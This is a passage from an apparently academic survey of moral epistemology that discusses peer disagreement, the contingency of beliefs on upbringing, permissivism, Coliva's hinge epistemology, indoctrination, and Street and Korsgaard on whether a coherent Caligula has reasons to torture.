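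Such a diagnosis is harder to find for abortion as a whole. Ann might discover that Beth relies on a false medical claim, which would make Beth's grounds worse than Ann's. But others on Beth's side do not rely on that claim, and Beth might stop relying on it without changing her mind. Ann may say that Beth's view suits her religious friends, and Beth may say that Ann's suits people who want an easier life. Unless one of them has evidence that such pressures distorted one side's thinking more than the other's, these suspicions cancel out, as they did for Jane and Eric. McGrath's argument seems strongest in disputes like this one.

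### May Ann favour her own judgement because it is hers?

If Ann can find no fault in Beth, she might still try to break the symmetry from her own point of view. Elga describes two such attempts. According to the *right-reasons view*, associated with Thomas Kelly, whoever has assessed the evidence correctly may keep her view, and the other should revise hers. This distinguishes between the friends, but neither can use it to find out which of them assessed the evidence correctly. According to the *extra weight view*, each may give her own assessment more weight because it is hers. Anyone who holds this view needs to explain why an assessment should count for more because it is her own.

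In *The moral evil demons*, Wedgwood (2010) argues that people may form moral beliefs directly on the basis of their present intuitions, without first showing that those intuitions are reliable. Ann can't form a belief directly on the basis of Beth's intuition. She can only learn that Beth has it and then work out what that is evidence for. So she can't trust Beth's intuitions in the way she trusts her own.

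Mogensen replies in *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters* with a case in which one person has both intuitions. A philosopher considers a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless somebody turns it onto a side track. The side track loops back towards the five, but the trolley would hit a man standing on it, and his body would stop the trolley. Turning the trolley strikes the philosopher as permissible. After a cigarette break, he rereads the case just as carefully, and now turning it strikes him as wrong. On Wedgwood's account, he could side with his present intuition unless he had some independent reason to trust the earlier one. Mogensen thinks he should clearly suspend judgement.

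Wedgwood also has an example that supports his view. If he learned that he would one day admire the police for torturing suspects, he would conclude that his moral sense was going to deteriorate, not that torture might be acceptable. Mogensen agrees, but explains this without favouring present intuitions simply because they are present. Either Wedgwood's present self or his future self must have gone badly wrong. He knows enough about his present state to rule out many sources of bias in it, but almost nothing about what will have happened to his future self. Ann can argue similarly about a stranger who disagrees with her. The argument is weaker when applied to Beth, a friend she knows well, and Beth can make it about Ann too.

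Mogensen still has to show that people should trust others' intuitions as well as their own past and future ones. He borrows a thought experiment from Derek Parfit. A dying man knows that surgeons will transplant one half of his brain into another body, and that the resulting person will find it permissible to turn the trolley. On a common view of personal identity, he survives if only one half is transplanted, but if both are, there will be two people and neither will be him. So if only his own intuitions gave him evidence, learning that a second transplant had succeeded would destroy his evidence about the trolley, which is hard to believe.

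Wedgwood could still insist that only present intuitions justify beliefs directly, and accept the odd result about the cigarette break. But even then, Beth may trust her intuitions just as Ann trusts hers.

In *Not just a truthometer* (2010), David Enoch argues that nobody can treat herself merely as a "truthometer", a device with a certain probability of indicating the truth. Ann has to judge Beth's reliability from her own point of view, using Beth's record as it looks to her. If Ann believes that abortion is permissible and Beth denies it, the disagreement itself looks to Ann like a mistake on Beth's part. Enoch thinks Ann may then trust herself more than Beth, unless she has some particular reason not to.

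Elga meant his race example to rule out this way of reasoning. He and Enoch disagree about how much of their own view a person can set aside. *More hope for conciliationism* lists Enoch among the critics who think that views like Elga's depend on false principles. Enoch doubts that much can be said in general about how to respond to a peer's disagreement.

People can, however, treat themselves partly as instruments. A colour-blind man who wants to know whether his tie matches his shirt may trust his wife's eyes. He uses his own judgement to decide that she sees colours better, so Enoch is right that he is still reasoning from his own point of view. But it doesn't follow that his opinion of the tie should get extra weight. Ann can likewise assess Beth using only beliefs that aren't in dispute. She runs out of such beliefs only when they disagree about most of what bears on the question.

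Wedgwood and Enoch explain why Ann starts from her own intuitions and why she cannot be neutral about everything at once. But if their arguments also justify her in preferring her own view, they justify Beth in preferring the opposite one, so they do not break the symmetry between the two friends.

### When nobody actually disagrees

Suppose Ann and Beth now learn that each holds her view because of the school she attended, and that each would have held the other's view if their parents had chosen differently. Does this give them any reason to doubt their views beyond the disagreement they already knew about?

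White doubts that contingency adds anything to disagreement. One way to test this is to remove the disagreement. Cohen thought that an imaginary twin who tolerated inequality should trouble him as much as a real one. White does not see why a hypothetical opponent should worry him. Someone could always disagree, whether Cohen's arguments are good or bad, so the possibility is no evidence about their quality. Actual disagreement, however, is slightly more likely if the arguments are bad.

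White also compares two scenarios with the same amount of disagreement. In one, everyone from Oxford accepts the distinction and everyone from Harvard rejects it. In the other, the same numbers accept and reject it, but their opinions have nothing to do with where they studied. White sees no clear reason why Cohen should worry less in the second scenario. If White is right, the accident of where Cohen studied gives him no reason to worry beyond the fact that so many able philosophers disagree with him.

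Mogensen (2016), in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, defends a version of this reduction. He uses "contingency anxiety" for the unease people feel when they discover that they would have believed the opposite if some arbitrary feature of their background had been different. His *Disagreement Hypothesis* is that if such a discovery gives someone a defeater, it does so because of what disagreement shows.

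The contingency of a belief is clearly not enough on its own to cast doubt on it. In one of his examples, Albert eats too much spaghetti, can't sleep, goes for a walk, and finds that the corner shop is open at one in the morning. If he liked spaghetti less, he would still believe that the shop closes at midnight. His liking for spaghetti has nothing to do with the shop's opening hours, but he has no reason to doubt what he saw.

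But Mogensen thinks White dismisses absent opponents too quickly. Suppose you are at dinner with seventeen experts in mental arithmetic. If you calculate that everyone owes $43 and they all say $45, you should doubt your answer. You would still have reason to doubt it if you zapped them with a ray gun that made them agree with you. The same is true if you had foreseen their answer and zapped them before they reached it, even though nobody would ever have disagreed. Mogensen compares this with a murder weapon that lacks the suspect's fingerprints. If you know the weapon would have his fingerprints on it if its handle were made of a different material, their absence doesn't help clear him.

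He concludes that a disagreement prevented only by an arbitrary fact should count for as much as an actual one. On this view, Cohen was right about his imaginary twin, because he has good reason to think the twin would have disagreed, not merely that he might have. But the force of the example depends on how well Cohen knows what his twin would have concluded after studying the arguments. The report of seventeen experts' answers is better evidence than a guess about the twin.

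### What the cause of a disagreement can add

Mogensen thinks that the cause of a disagreement affects how much it should matter, so on his view Ann still has reason to consider the schools as well as Beth. Suppose two people disagree about whether immigration lowers the wages of low-skilled workers, and one knows that the other has not seen the latest study. She need not change her mind. If she also knows that he would find the study full of errors and keep his opinion, she has more reason to worry, because the fact that he hasn't seen it no longer explains why they disagree.

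Before learning about the schools, Ann might have thought that Beth had missed an argument or had not thought hard enough. If she learns that the schools explain the whole difference, and has no reason to think one school better than the other, she can no longer explain their disagreement that way. Contingency can therefore make a disagreement harder to dismiss, even if contingency without disagreement would be harmless. This also gives Mogensen a reason to reject White's verdict on the two patterns of opinion. When opinions divide neatly between universities, Cohen has less reason to think that his opponents reached theirs through their own fault.

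Contingency can also make a disagreement less important. Elga's point about 99 peers depends on their having judged independently. If all 99 learned their view from one persuasive teacher and never examined it for themselves, they provide little more evidence than the teacher does. Suppose Ann has ten allies who worked out their views separately, while Beth has fifty who repeat what they heard in the same classroom. Ann should not give much weight to Beth's greater numbers. This favours neither friend in general, because Ann has to discount her own allies in the same way if they all learned their view at her school.

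Vavova resists reducing contingency to disagreement. She holds that disagreement matters because it can be evidence that one has made a mistake, and that other things can be evidence of this too. Her example of the pet-therapy volunteer shows this, especially if the experimenters tell the volunteer that she was definitely primed. On the figures used earlier, primed volunteers always conclude that the therapy works, so her conclusion is no evidence that it does, and her confidence should drop to 0.5. Yet nobody has disagreed with her, and she cannot say that she would have disagreed if she had seen the harmless video. Unprimed volunteers conclude that the therapy works with a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so she would have been as likely to agree as not.

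Mogensen can reply that this is not contingency anxiety as he defines it. He likewise excludes the discovery that one is a brain in a vat, because the doubt it raises does not come from what one would otherwise have believed. This reply saves his hypothesis by narrowing it. An accident can still undermine a belief without any disagreement if we know it cut the belief off from the evidence. Ann knows only that her school is why her view differs from Beth's. Until she learns something bad about how the school taught, her reason for doubt does seem to depend on Beth, or on someone like her.

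### The moral lottery

Evolutionary debunking arguments raise a similar question about the human species. They start from the claim that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs because those beliefs helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, not because they were true. The philosopher Sharon Street asks readers to imagine all the moral judgements that humans could have made but don't, such as that infanticide is laudable or that plants matter more than people. If moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes, she argues, it would take extraordinary luck for evolution to have given us the right judgements.

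Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, points out that this argument relies on a premise its defenders rarely state, that creatures with a different evolutionary history would have had moral beliefs that *contradict* ours. Most of these beliefs must be wrong only if they contradict one another. If ten groups all disagree with one another, and none has special reason to think itself better placed, each has at most a one-in-ten chance of being right. This is the lottery of his title, a metaphor he adapts from Street.

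Dogramaci rejects the premise. If our evolutionary cousins applied a word that sounds like "laudable" to infanticide, they would not necessarily mean what we mean by "laudable". On some theories of meaning, what a community's words mean depends partly on what would make most of its beliefs true, so its moral words might refer to just the things its members usually apply them to. In that case, the cousins would have different moral concepts and would not be contradicting us, just as someone talking about a river bank does not contradict someone talking about a bank that holds money. Dogramaci doubts it is obvious whether even the ancient Egyptians and Aztecs disagreed about whether it was "permissible" to cut out a human heart as a sacrifice.

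This may matter for distant communities, but it has little bearing on Ann and Beth, who learned the word "permissible" from much the same people and use it to argue with each other. Dogramaci himself finds it intuitive that he disagrees with his colleagues and his congressman. The evolutionary argument could not favour either friend, since they have the same evolutionary history. At most, it would give both of them a reason to doubt the moral abilities they share.

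### Acting on a judgement that could have been otherwise

Before most of this debate took place, George Sher (2001) argued in *But I Could Be Wrong* that contingency and controversy together seriously challenge the authority of people's moral judgements. If Ann knew only that her upbringing had shaped her views, she might have no more to worry about than people who learned arithmetic by rote. If she knew only that Beth disagreed, she could tell herself that she had weighed the considerations better. But a different upbringing would have led her to weigh them as Beth does, so she needs some reason to think that her own upbringing made her the better judge.

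The same challenge applies to some factual beliefs. Sher thinks that people who weigh the same evidence differently and disagree about the causes of intergenerational poverty should all be diffident about their views. But like Cohen's believer in a round earth, he is not troubled that another upbringing would have made him a creationist, because he can see that creationists lack evidence he has or fail to respond to it. Thoughtful people dispute far fewer of his factual beliefs than of his moral ones, so he thinks the combination of disagreement and contingency threatens morality much more.

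Reflection may help even if upbringing has also shaped how people reflect. Sher considers theorists who hold that past moral thinking has mostly served to justify the power of the privileged. Even if they are right, this doesn't show that reflection is useless, because they are using reflection to expose the mistake. Ann and Beth might each find such a mistake in their own outlook, though finding it might not bring them closer together.

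Sher's own reply is practical. Ann has to decide what to do, and she cannot decide without relying on some judgement about what she ought to do. Even if she follows Beth's advice, she relies on her own judgement that Beth is the person to follow. So it may be reasonable for her to act on her moral judgement even if she cannot show that it is better than Beth's.

This gives Ann a reason to act on her view without making the view more likely to be true, and it gives Beth the same reason. It is most convincing when Ann is deciding for herself. If she is pregnant, she has to choose, and she can hardly choose from Beth's point of view. But a law on abortion would bind Beth too, and Ann's need to act on her own judgement does not explain why Beth should have to live by that judgement.

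## The believer who keeps her faith: can opposed outlooks both be rational?

Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, recalls arguing about religion with a very religious friend she calls Carmen. Each found the other's replies unsatisfactory. Finally Schoenfield said that Carmen believed as she did only because of the people around her and would have believed something else if she had grown up elsewhere, and asked how she could be so sure she was right. Carmen had clearly thought of this before, and it troubled her deeply. Another friend, Joe, said it was the only challenge to his faith that had ever really concerned him.

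Schoenfield tries to answer the challenge on her friends' behalf. Sher argued that Ann may *act* on a judgement she cannot show to be better than Beth's. Schoenfield thinks Carmen may also keep *believing* with nearly as much confidence, provided she accepts that people who reject her religion can be just as rational as she is.

### Two ways to weigh the same evidence

Schoenfield's answer depends on *permissivism*, the view that one body of evidence can rationally support more than one opinion. Opponents think that if two people share all their evidence and still disagree, at least one of them is irrational. Schoenfield defends a strong form of permissivism, on which the same evidence can permit one person to believe a claim and another to believe it is false.

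Schoenfield borrows an example from Gideon Rosen. Palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, although they read the same books and papers, and it seems harsh to call everyone on one side irrational. No two people share *all* their evidence, but most of what they don't share is irrelevant. Knowing more about the layout of grocery stores in Ohio, for example, doesn't help someone judge what happened to the dinosaurs. Schoenfield also doubts that rationality is as exact as her opponents need it to be. On their view, a person must see some precise number of black ravens, perhaps 28, before she may believe that all ravens are black.

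Smith (2023), in *Permissivism*, a survey of the debate, is warier of the examples. She cites Ballantyne's suggestion that readers who hear about thoughtful, competent scientists may be judging that the scientists are generally rational. That would not show that both sides are rational about the dinosaurs.

Schoenfield explains rational disagreement by people's *epistemic standards*, their ways of getting from evidence to opinions. Suppose Maria and Paul are investigating whether an asteroid killed the dinosaurs. Before they look at a new rock sample, Maria thinks the theory 60 per cent likely and Paul thinks it 20 per cent likely. They agree that the sample is twice as likely to look as it does if the theory is true. Maria's confidence should then be

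0.6 × 2 / (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.75,

and Paul's should be

0.2 × 2 / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.33.

Maria and Paul have seen the same sample and agree about how strongly it counts, but Maria thinks the theory is probably true and Paul thinks it is probably false. If both starting points were reasonable given what each knew before, a permissivist can call both conclusions rational. Permissivists need not accept every starting point, and Schoenfield thinks the best version of the view limits which ones are reasonable.

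### Drugged coffee and a man in a cave

To find out why irrelevant influences are worrying, Schoenfield begins with an easy case. You solve a logic problem. Then you learn that your teacher tossed a coin to decide whether to put a drug in your coffee that makes people reason badly and nearly always get the answer wrong. You should clearly become less confident, but there are two possible explanations of why:

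- *Rational Independence*: setting aside your reasoning about the problem, there is a significant chance that your belief is not rational.
- *Truth Independence*: setting aside your reasoning about the problem, there is a significant chance that your belief is not true.

Both explanations apply in the logic problem, but Schoenfield argues that in Carmen's case only Truth Independence gives a reason for doubt. Schoenfield assumes, without argument, that the evidence about God permits both belief and disbelief. If so, Carmen's community gave her one set of rational standards, and another community would have given her a different set. Her belief would have been rational either way, but it might easily have been false.

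Schoenfield rejects Truth Independence by imagining a perfectly rational man alone in a cave, considering the arguments about God. He concludes that God exists, but recognises that someone else could rationally conclude the opposite from the same evidence. If he sets aside his reasoning, he has no grounds for expecting that his opinion is the true one of the two. Truth Independence would therefore require him to give up his belief, even though no irrelevant influence, such as drugs or teaching, has affected him. It would require the same of anyone in a permissive case, so if permissivism is true, the principle must be false. Carmen is then left with Rational Independence, which gives her no reason to worry.

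The argument is valid, but someone who thinks the man in the cave should suspend judgement can run it in reverse and conclude that Carmen should too. If Carmen thinks atheism is as rational as her faith, she already has a problem, and the argument shows that her upbringing doesn't add another. It does less to show that she can keep her faith despite that problem, and Vavova replies that even permissivists can get evidence that they are mistaken.

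Schoenfield is less confident that Cohen's belief is rational. Cohen learned to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction as a graduate student at Oxford, when he already had standards of reasoning, and those standards may have supported a different view. If his training there led him to violate them without noticing, his belief may be irrational. Schoenfield says beliefs from early childhood are less likely to conflict with a person's other beliefs, because so many of the others formed with the early ones already in place.

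This most protects beliefs that people acquired when they were least able to question them. A childhood belief may fit well with someone's other beliefs because it shaped them, and a false belief can shape them as well as a true one.

### The random pill

Roger White's best-known objection to permissivism involves two pills. Suppose the evidence on some question permits both belief and disbelief. You can either examine the evidence or take one of two pills at random, one of which will make you believe and the other disbelieve. Either pill would give you an opinion that the evidence permits, so examining the evidence seems pointless. And if you remembered taking the pill, you could hardly keep your opinion, because you would know that you could just as easily have had the opposite one. If the comparison is fair, Carmen's faith is no better justified than a belief produced by a pill.

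Schoenfield answers that it matters how the pill works. If it leaves your standards alone, it may give you a belief that conflicts with them. If it changes your standards, the new ones will be standards you now think less likely to lead you to the truth. On her account, part of having standards is taking them to be *truth-conducive*, which means expecting them to make you confident of truths and doubtful of falsehoods. So a person who wants a true belief will refuse both kinds of pill.

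Sally, an atheist who is impressed by the amount of suffering in the world and by the simplicity of a universe without God, can give the same answer. She knows that other people give more weight to the apparent design in nature, and she considers them rational but less likely to be right. If someone asks her why, she can only give her arguments for atheism. She has no reason to trust her standards that is independent of them, but Schoenfield points out that her opponents can't give an independent reason for thinking that *their* standards are the only rational ones either.

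This account makes sense of a remark that sounded odd in Cohen's discussion: "Your grounds are as good as mine, and I still believe you are wrong." Sally means that the other person's grounds are as rational as hers but less likely to lead to the truth.

The account also gives different advice before and after an influence. Schoenfield advises against taking the pill, but says not to worry if you have already taken it. She considers a student who is undecided about the analytic/synthetic distinction and learns that she has a place at Oxford, where she knows she will rationally come to accept it. Schoenfield says the student shouldn't accept the distinction at once to save time, because people should defer to their better-informed future selves only if those selves will have the same standards. Similarly, an atheist needn't ask a priest whether Jesus performed miracles, even if the priest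 knows the Bible better. But once Oxford has changed the student's standards, she may trust the new ones.

By this reasoning, Jill could keep the belief in God that she owes to a coin toss and a drug, as long as the drug gave her rational standards. That is hard to accept, since the coin would have landed the same way whether or not God exists.

### Does it help that one's own standards look best?

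Schoenfield's reply explains why Carmen would not want to exchange her standards for Sally's. But Sally would not want to exchange hers for Carmen's either, so the reply doesn't help a bystander decide which of them to believe. Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, argues that the reply protects people's beliefs from the charge of arbitrariness but leaves their standards open to it. Ye (2019) reports that opponents of permissivism make the same complaint. In a note, Schoenfield accepts that luck, not any rational ability, explains why some people have truth-conducive standards and others don't.

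Smith raises two further difficulties. First, if Carmen thinks Sally has responded rationally to the same evidence and still got the answer wrong, Carmen seems to be claiming a way to reach the truth other than responding rationally to evidence, and it is unclear what that could be. Second, if rational standards always rate themselves above their rivals, nobody with rational standards could ever have reason to question them, although people can be as wrong about standards as about anything else, and Carmen was already questioning hers. In *Meditations on Beliefs Formed Arbitrarily*, Schoenfield later returned to the problem from the point of view of someone with such doubts, and acknowledged that some of philosophers' answers won't help that person much.

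Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec defend permissivism without requiring people to think their own standards are best. In an example that Smith discusses, ten people in a room have the same evidence but use different methods to reason from it. On each question, nine get the right answer and one gets it wrong, and nobody can predict who will be wrong. Each person is right 90 per cent of the time, so each can reasonably trust her own answer while admitting that the other methods are just as good.

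But suppose two of them compare answers and disagree. One of the two must be the person who got it wrong, and it is equally likely to be either, so both should now be only 50 per cent confident. Smith uses a similar case to argue that having reliable methods doesn't entitle both people to keep their beliefs once they have compared notes. Carmen and Schoenfield have compared notes, so the argument bears on them too, although this arithmetic doesn't fix how confident Carmen should be, because nobody has a track record in religion like the one in the room.

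Smith's solution is that permissive cases exist, but the people in them can't rationally recognise this while keeping their opinions. The man in the cave can rationally believe in God while a man in another cave rationally doesn't, until one of them decides that the opposite opinion is equally rational. On this view, Carmen loses her entitlement to her belief by making the admission that Schoenfield asks of her. Schoenfield thinks it implausible that people could never know they were in a permissive case, but Smith allows that outsiders with different evidence can know it.

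Other permissivists look for a reason to prefer one's own standards without thinking them better in general. Simpson thinks the standards that suit a person depend on that person's abilities. Someone who is good with figures might do best by relying on statistics, while a shrewd judge of character might do better by assessing witnesses, and each could admit that the other's approach is equally rational. Laura Callahan, whose view Smith also describes, thinks that when the evidence is murky, people can give themselves a reason to be more trusting or more cautious by committing to that attitude. Some believers may do this when they decide to keep their faith. But Sally can commit to caution in the same way, and neither commitment makes God's existence more or less likely.

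### Which inherited commitments are rational?

Schoenfield's defence of Sally relies on the fact that people can't justify their standards independently of those standards. Coliva starts from a similar thought in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, but she reaches a less comfortable conclusion about religion. People can investigate some questions only by taking other things for granted. Wittgenstein called these things *hinges*, because a door can turn only if its hinges stay put. A geologist who treats fossils as evidence about the distant past, for example, takes for granted that the Earth didn't come into existence a few minutes ago with the fossils already in it. Children usually absorb such things along with everything else they learn, rather than as separate lessons.

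Coliva sorts hinges by the work they do:

- *De jure* hinges make reasoning of a basic kind possible. Unless people take it for granted that there are physical objects, they can't treat what they see as evidence about a table or a tree.
- *De facto* hinges are factual claims that people have stopped investigating, often because the evidence is overwhelming. Astronomers no longer check whether the Earth orbits the Sun. Before 1969, people could reasonably take it for granted that nobody had been to the Moon.
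- *Nurtured* hinges belong to religion and other areas where values matter, and people usually get them from the culture they grew up in. "God exists" is her main example.

Someone can rationally hold *de jure* and *de facto* hinges even though she absorbed them from her community. She can't reason about the world without the *de jure* ones, and she can revise the *de facto* ones in light of new evidence, as people did after the Moon landing. A nurtured hinge becomes a problem when she realises that her reasons for it either assume what they are meant to prove or are no stronger than her opponent's. Carmen may cite the Bible as the revealed word of God, but that assumes God exists. An atheist may answer that science explains everything without God, and Carmen will reply that God could have a purpose in all the causes that scientists discover. Coliva calls this a *deep disagreement* because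 neither side has a stronger or non-circular reason. Coliva doesn't think agnosticism is the only rational position left, since an agnostic merely declines to say which kind of evidence should count.

So Coliva and Schoenfield disagree about what follows when people can't argue any further for their commitments. Schoenfield infers that nobody can fairly demand independent support for Carmen's standards. Coliva exempts only commitments without which nobody could reason. Coliva's distinction seems principled, because people can give up belief in God and still weigh evidence, whereas it is hard to say what would count as evidence about the world for someone who gave up belief in physical objects. It also means that Carmen can't defend her faith by pointing out that everyone takes something for granted.

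Coliva is more tentative about moral hinges. "Killing is wrong" is too simple to be one, because people argue about self-defence, but "unmotivated killing is bad" may be a *de jure* hinge. Someone who doubted it would seem unable to take part in moral reasoning, not merely mistaken. "Slavery is wrong" resembles a *de facto* hinge. It wasn't one in antiquity, but people have since found so many good reasons to condemn slavery that they can treat the question as closed. Learning that we would have accepted slavery if we had been raised in ancient Greece therefore gives us no reason to doubt that it is wrong.

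"Eating meat is wrong" looks more like a nurtured hinge. Where Eric sees a piece of meat, Jane may see part of an unjustly killed animal, and Coliva thinks either would need something like a conversion to see it the other way. If so, knowing how they came by their views undermines both views. But Coliva adds in a note that she is inclined to think the reasons for vegetarianism are stronger, and that it may be becoming a *de facto* hinge for everyone, in which case only Eric's view is undermined.

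We can't use her categories to settle which description is right, because deciding whether a moral disagreement is deep requires judging how strong the reasons on each side are, and Jane and Eric will judge this differently. An ancient slaveholder might have said that arguments against slavery begged the question too. Whether the history of abolition gives an independent reason to reject his complaint is a separate question.

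### Indoctrination

A test of the upbringing itself might avoid this difficulty. In *Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief*, DiPaolo and Simpson (2016) describe Ernest, a minister in New York in the 1880s who preaches against votes for women. A radical aunt had introduced him to the work of the feminist writer Margaret Fuller, but his seminary teachers rebuked him for his interest in it. When his aunt tells him that he opposes women's suffrage only because of how he grew up, she is pointing out an accident of upbringing, but she also suspects that his teachers made it hard for him to think otherwise.

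DiPaolo and Simpson suggest five signs of indoctrination: teachers discourage critical questions, present belief as a matter of loyalty to the group, teach students to trust believers and distrust opponents, attach pride to belief and shame or fear to doubt, and repeat the doctrine far more than learning requires. Not every case shows all five, and indoctrination comes in degrees. A child in a closed religious community is a clear case, while a graduate student among like-minded scholars, as Cohen was, may show some of the signs. A father who frightens his toddler away from a hot stove isn't indoctrinating her, because she is too young to follow the reasons and can learn them later.

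Carmen can therefore investigate what actually happened in her upbringing, as DiPaolo and Simpson recommend. This is more useful than checking whether she has met her own standards. They think such a check is mostly redundant, since she has presumably been trying to meet them all along, and indoctrination may have damaged her ability to tell whether she has. She could ask relatives and old teachers, revisit her school, compare her education with other people's, or live for a time outside her community. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, for example, came to reject the racism of his childhood after leaving home at eighteen.

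They also argue that anyone who discovers that she was indoctrinated should lose confidence, whatever she believes. Real-world indoctrination mostly produces false beliefs by anyone's standards. A Christian who thinks it usually produces Jews, Muslims and atheists must think it usually produces false beliefs. So she should treat her own indoctrinated beliefs a little like a headline that turns out to come from a satirical newspaper.

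That argument proves less than it seems to. If four closed sects of equal size teach incompatible doctrines, at most a quarter of their members have learned the truth, but the same is true of four equally large open-minded families with incompatible religions. And if a question has only two answers, as whether eating meat is wrong may have, most indoctrinated people could have been taught the right one. DiPaolo and Simpson allow that indoctrination might be merely unreliable, which would still call for some loss of confidence. The stronger reason to distrust indoctrination is that it prevents correction, since a child who isn't allowed to ask questions will hold on to a false belief as firmly as a true one.

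This test can break a symmetry. Suppose Jane's parents answered her questions and sent her to a school where most children ate meat, while Eric's father mocked vegetarians and said only a traitor to the family would become one. Eric has a reason for doubt that Jane lacks, and a bystander with no opinion about meat could see it. If Jane's family had threatened her with disgrace and Eric's had welcomed argument, the test would favour Eric. If both families had welcomed questions, it would favour neither, and Carmen and Sally could both pass it too.

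Some communities may reject the test. A traditional believer could say that people learn moral truths through loyalty and reverence, and that teaching children to question everything also shapes them. DiPaolo and Simpson deny that exposing children to other outlooks is indoctrination, though they don't argue for this. But even the traditional believer probably thinks that rival sects have used loyalty and fear to keep their members in error, so she needs a reason to think her own community used them differently.

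## The coherent Caligula: can reason alone condemn opposed values?

A man could have honest teachers, read every serious book against his values, and still have appalling values. In a 1999 article, Allan Gibbard imagines a coherent version of Caligula, the Roman emperor with a reputation for killing on a whim. This Caligula wants above all to torture people for fun. He knows what torture does to his victims, makes no errors of logic, and doesn't change his mind however long he reflects, so an opponent has no mistake to point out to him.

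Some people might call Jane's and Eric's views about meat equally good, but hardly anyone would say the same of Caligula's outlook and its opposite, so he is a useful test. If clear thinking and full information would not turn even Caligula against torture, they may not lead Jane and Eric to agree either.

### What reasons Caligula has

A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, whether or not it moves anyone to do it. Metaethical theories differ over whether Caligula has a normative reason to torture, and whether he has one to stop.

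Realists can say that the pain of Caligula's victims is a reason for him to stop even though he doesn't care about it. On this view he is missing a fact, like someone who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth. But no measurement will reveal this fact to him, and he can reply that everyone else is missing the fact that torture is worth doing. A quietist would point to what torture does to people and deny that the argument needs Caligula's agreement.

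Gibbard, an expressivist, denies that Caligula has a reason to torture. On his account, thinking about what Caligula has reason to do is, roughly, deciding what to do if one were in Caligula's place, with his desires. Gibbard can decide now, with the values he actually has, against torturing anyone in that situation, though Caligula decides in favor of it.

Barros (2019), in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, recommends a theory of language in which Caligula and his critics contradict each other because they make claims about the same thing, but whether a claim is true depends on the standards of the person making it. This avoids the problem that relativism can make it sound as if they are talking past each other.

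Constructivists disagree about Caligula. Kantian constructivists think every agent's standpoint, including his, contains a commitment that rules out torture. They appeal to what Walden calls "practical reason as such", a faculty that all agents share. Humean constructivists think an agent's reasons depend on what that agent happens to value.

### Street's defence of eccentrics

Sharon Street, who also gave the evolutionary argument against realism, is a Humean constructivist. On her definition, which Guardo quotes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, a consideration is a reason for someone to act when the judgement that it is one "withstands scrutiny" from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons. Her 2009 paper "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" discusses "ideally coherent eccentrics", people with bizarre values and no inconsistencies.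 She accepts that a truly coherent Caligula would have the reasons he thinks he has.

Suppose a woman judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, and she knows she can get there only by plane. If she insists she has no reason to board a plane, Street thinks she hasn't really made the first judgement. If she didn't know that flying was the only way, she would still have a reason to board, because her own aim commits her to whatever it requires.

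People can therefore be wrong about their reasons by their own standards. Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, imagines Laura, who thinks she has reason to order bluefin tuna. She also thinks nobody should order dishes made from endangered species, but she doesn't know that bluefin tuna is one. When she finds out, she can say that she was mistaken all along. Eric may be mistaken in the same way if he thinks farmers should spare animals needless pain and has false beliefs about how farms work. Gibbard's description of Caligula rules out this kind of mistake.

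On Street's view, what matters to people depends on the values they start with, which could have been different. People have many reasons in common because they share a human nature, not because reason alone would give every possible agent the same ones.

Street presents this as an analysis of what valuing something involves, not as a judgement about what people should do. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a seminar handout, challenges that description. Suppose Caligula thinks his neighbour has conclusive reason to get to Rome. Caligula's outlook then implies that the neighbour has a reason to take a plane, but it doesn't follow that the neighbour has one. So people don't generally have a reason just because someone's outlook implies that they do. Street needs the further claim that they do have it when they are judging their own reasons, and that claim is normative. Realists who think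 Caligula has no reason to torture will reject it, so they need not accept her conclusion about him.

Street has also argued that constructivism follows from every possible standpoint, including a realist's. Guardo objects that she can't combine this with her view that reasons for *belief* also depend on a thinker's standpoint. On that view, a thinker who didn't care whether scientific explanations were simple or clear might have no reason to accept her evolutionary argument. Guardo doesn't think this matters much in practice, since actual realists care about such things.

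### A visitor from another planet

Street thinks people misjudge eccentrics because they picture an ordinary human being with one odd preference. The man in her title, who comes from Derek Parfit, cares about pain in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. Suppose he minds the agony as much as anyone once Tuesday arrives. As *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains, Street points out that his earlier and later selves would then be in conflict. His preference is simple to state, but it would disrupt his whole life. On Monday, for example, he would have to make sure that he couldn't cancel a painful operation on Tuesday.

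Caligula becomes stranger in the same way. Cruel people usually want other things too, such as friendship, admiration or safety, and these desires can give them reasons to stop. Many also tell themselves that their victims deserve to suffer, a belief that someone could correct. A coherent Caligula must still prefer torture after vividly imagining the pain and everything else he could do for fun. Street concludes that an accurately imagined eccentric would look "more like an interesting visitor from another planet than a human being". Saying that such a creature has reason to torture is less shocking than saying it of a human tyrant.

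This gives some hope that real tyrants are mistaken by their own standards. But if a coherent torturer is possible, coherence does not rule out torture. People much less strange than Caligula also raise the problem. Someone who is kind to his family but gives no weight to outsiders would have recognisably human values, and they might well be consistent.

Street also separates what Caligula has reason to do from what morality requires. She denies that morality follows from practical reason alone, so an act can be morally monstrous even if the agent hasn't overlooked any reason against it. Other people can condemn Caligula and have excellent reasons to lock him up. But many people also think the victim's pain gives *Caligula* a reason to stop, and Street cannot agree.

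### Korsgaard's argument from humanity

Christine Korsgaard, the best-known Kantian constructivist, argues that nobody like Caligula could be fully coherent. Her lectures *The Sources of Normativity*, which became a book in 1996, start from the fact that people can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person who reflects cannot act on a desire merely because she has it. She must take it to be a reason.
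2. To decide whether it is a reason, she asks whether acting on it fits a *practical identity*, a description under which she values herself, such as mother, doctor or citizen.
3. She could give up almost any of these identities, but she needs some identity, because without one she would have no reasons and could not act.
4. That need comes from her humanity, which here means her nature as a reflective creature who must have reasons to act.
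5. If she treats anything as a reason, she must therefore value her own humanity.
6. Reasons are public, not private, so she must value other people's humanity too.

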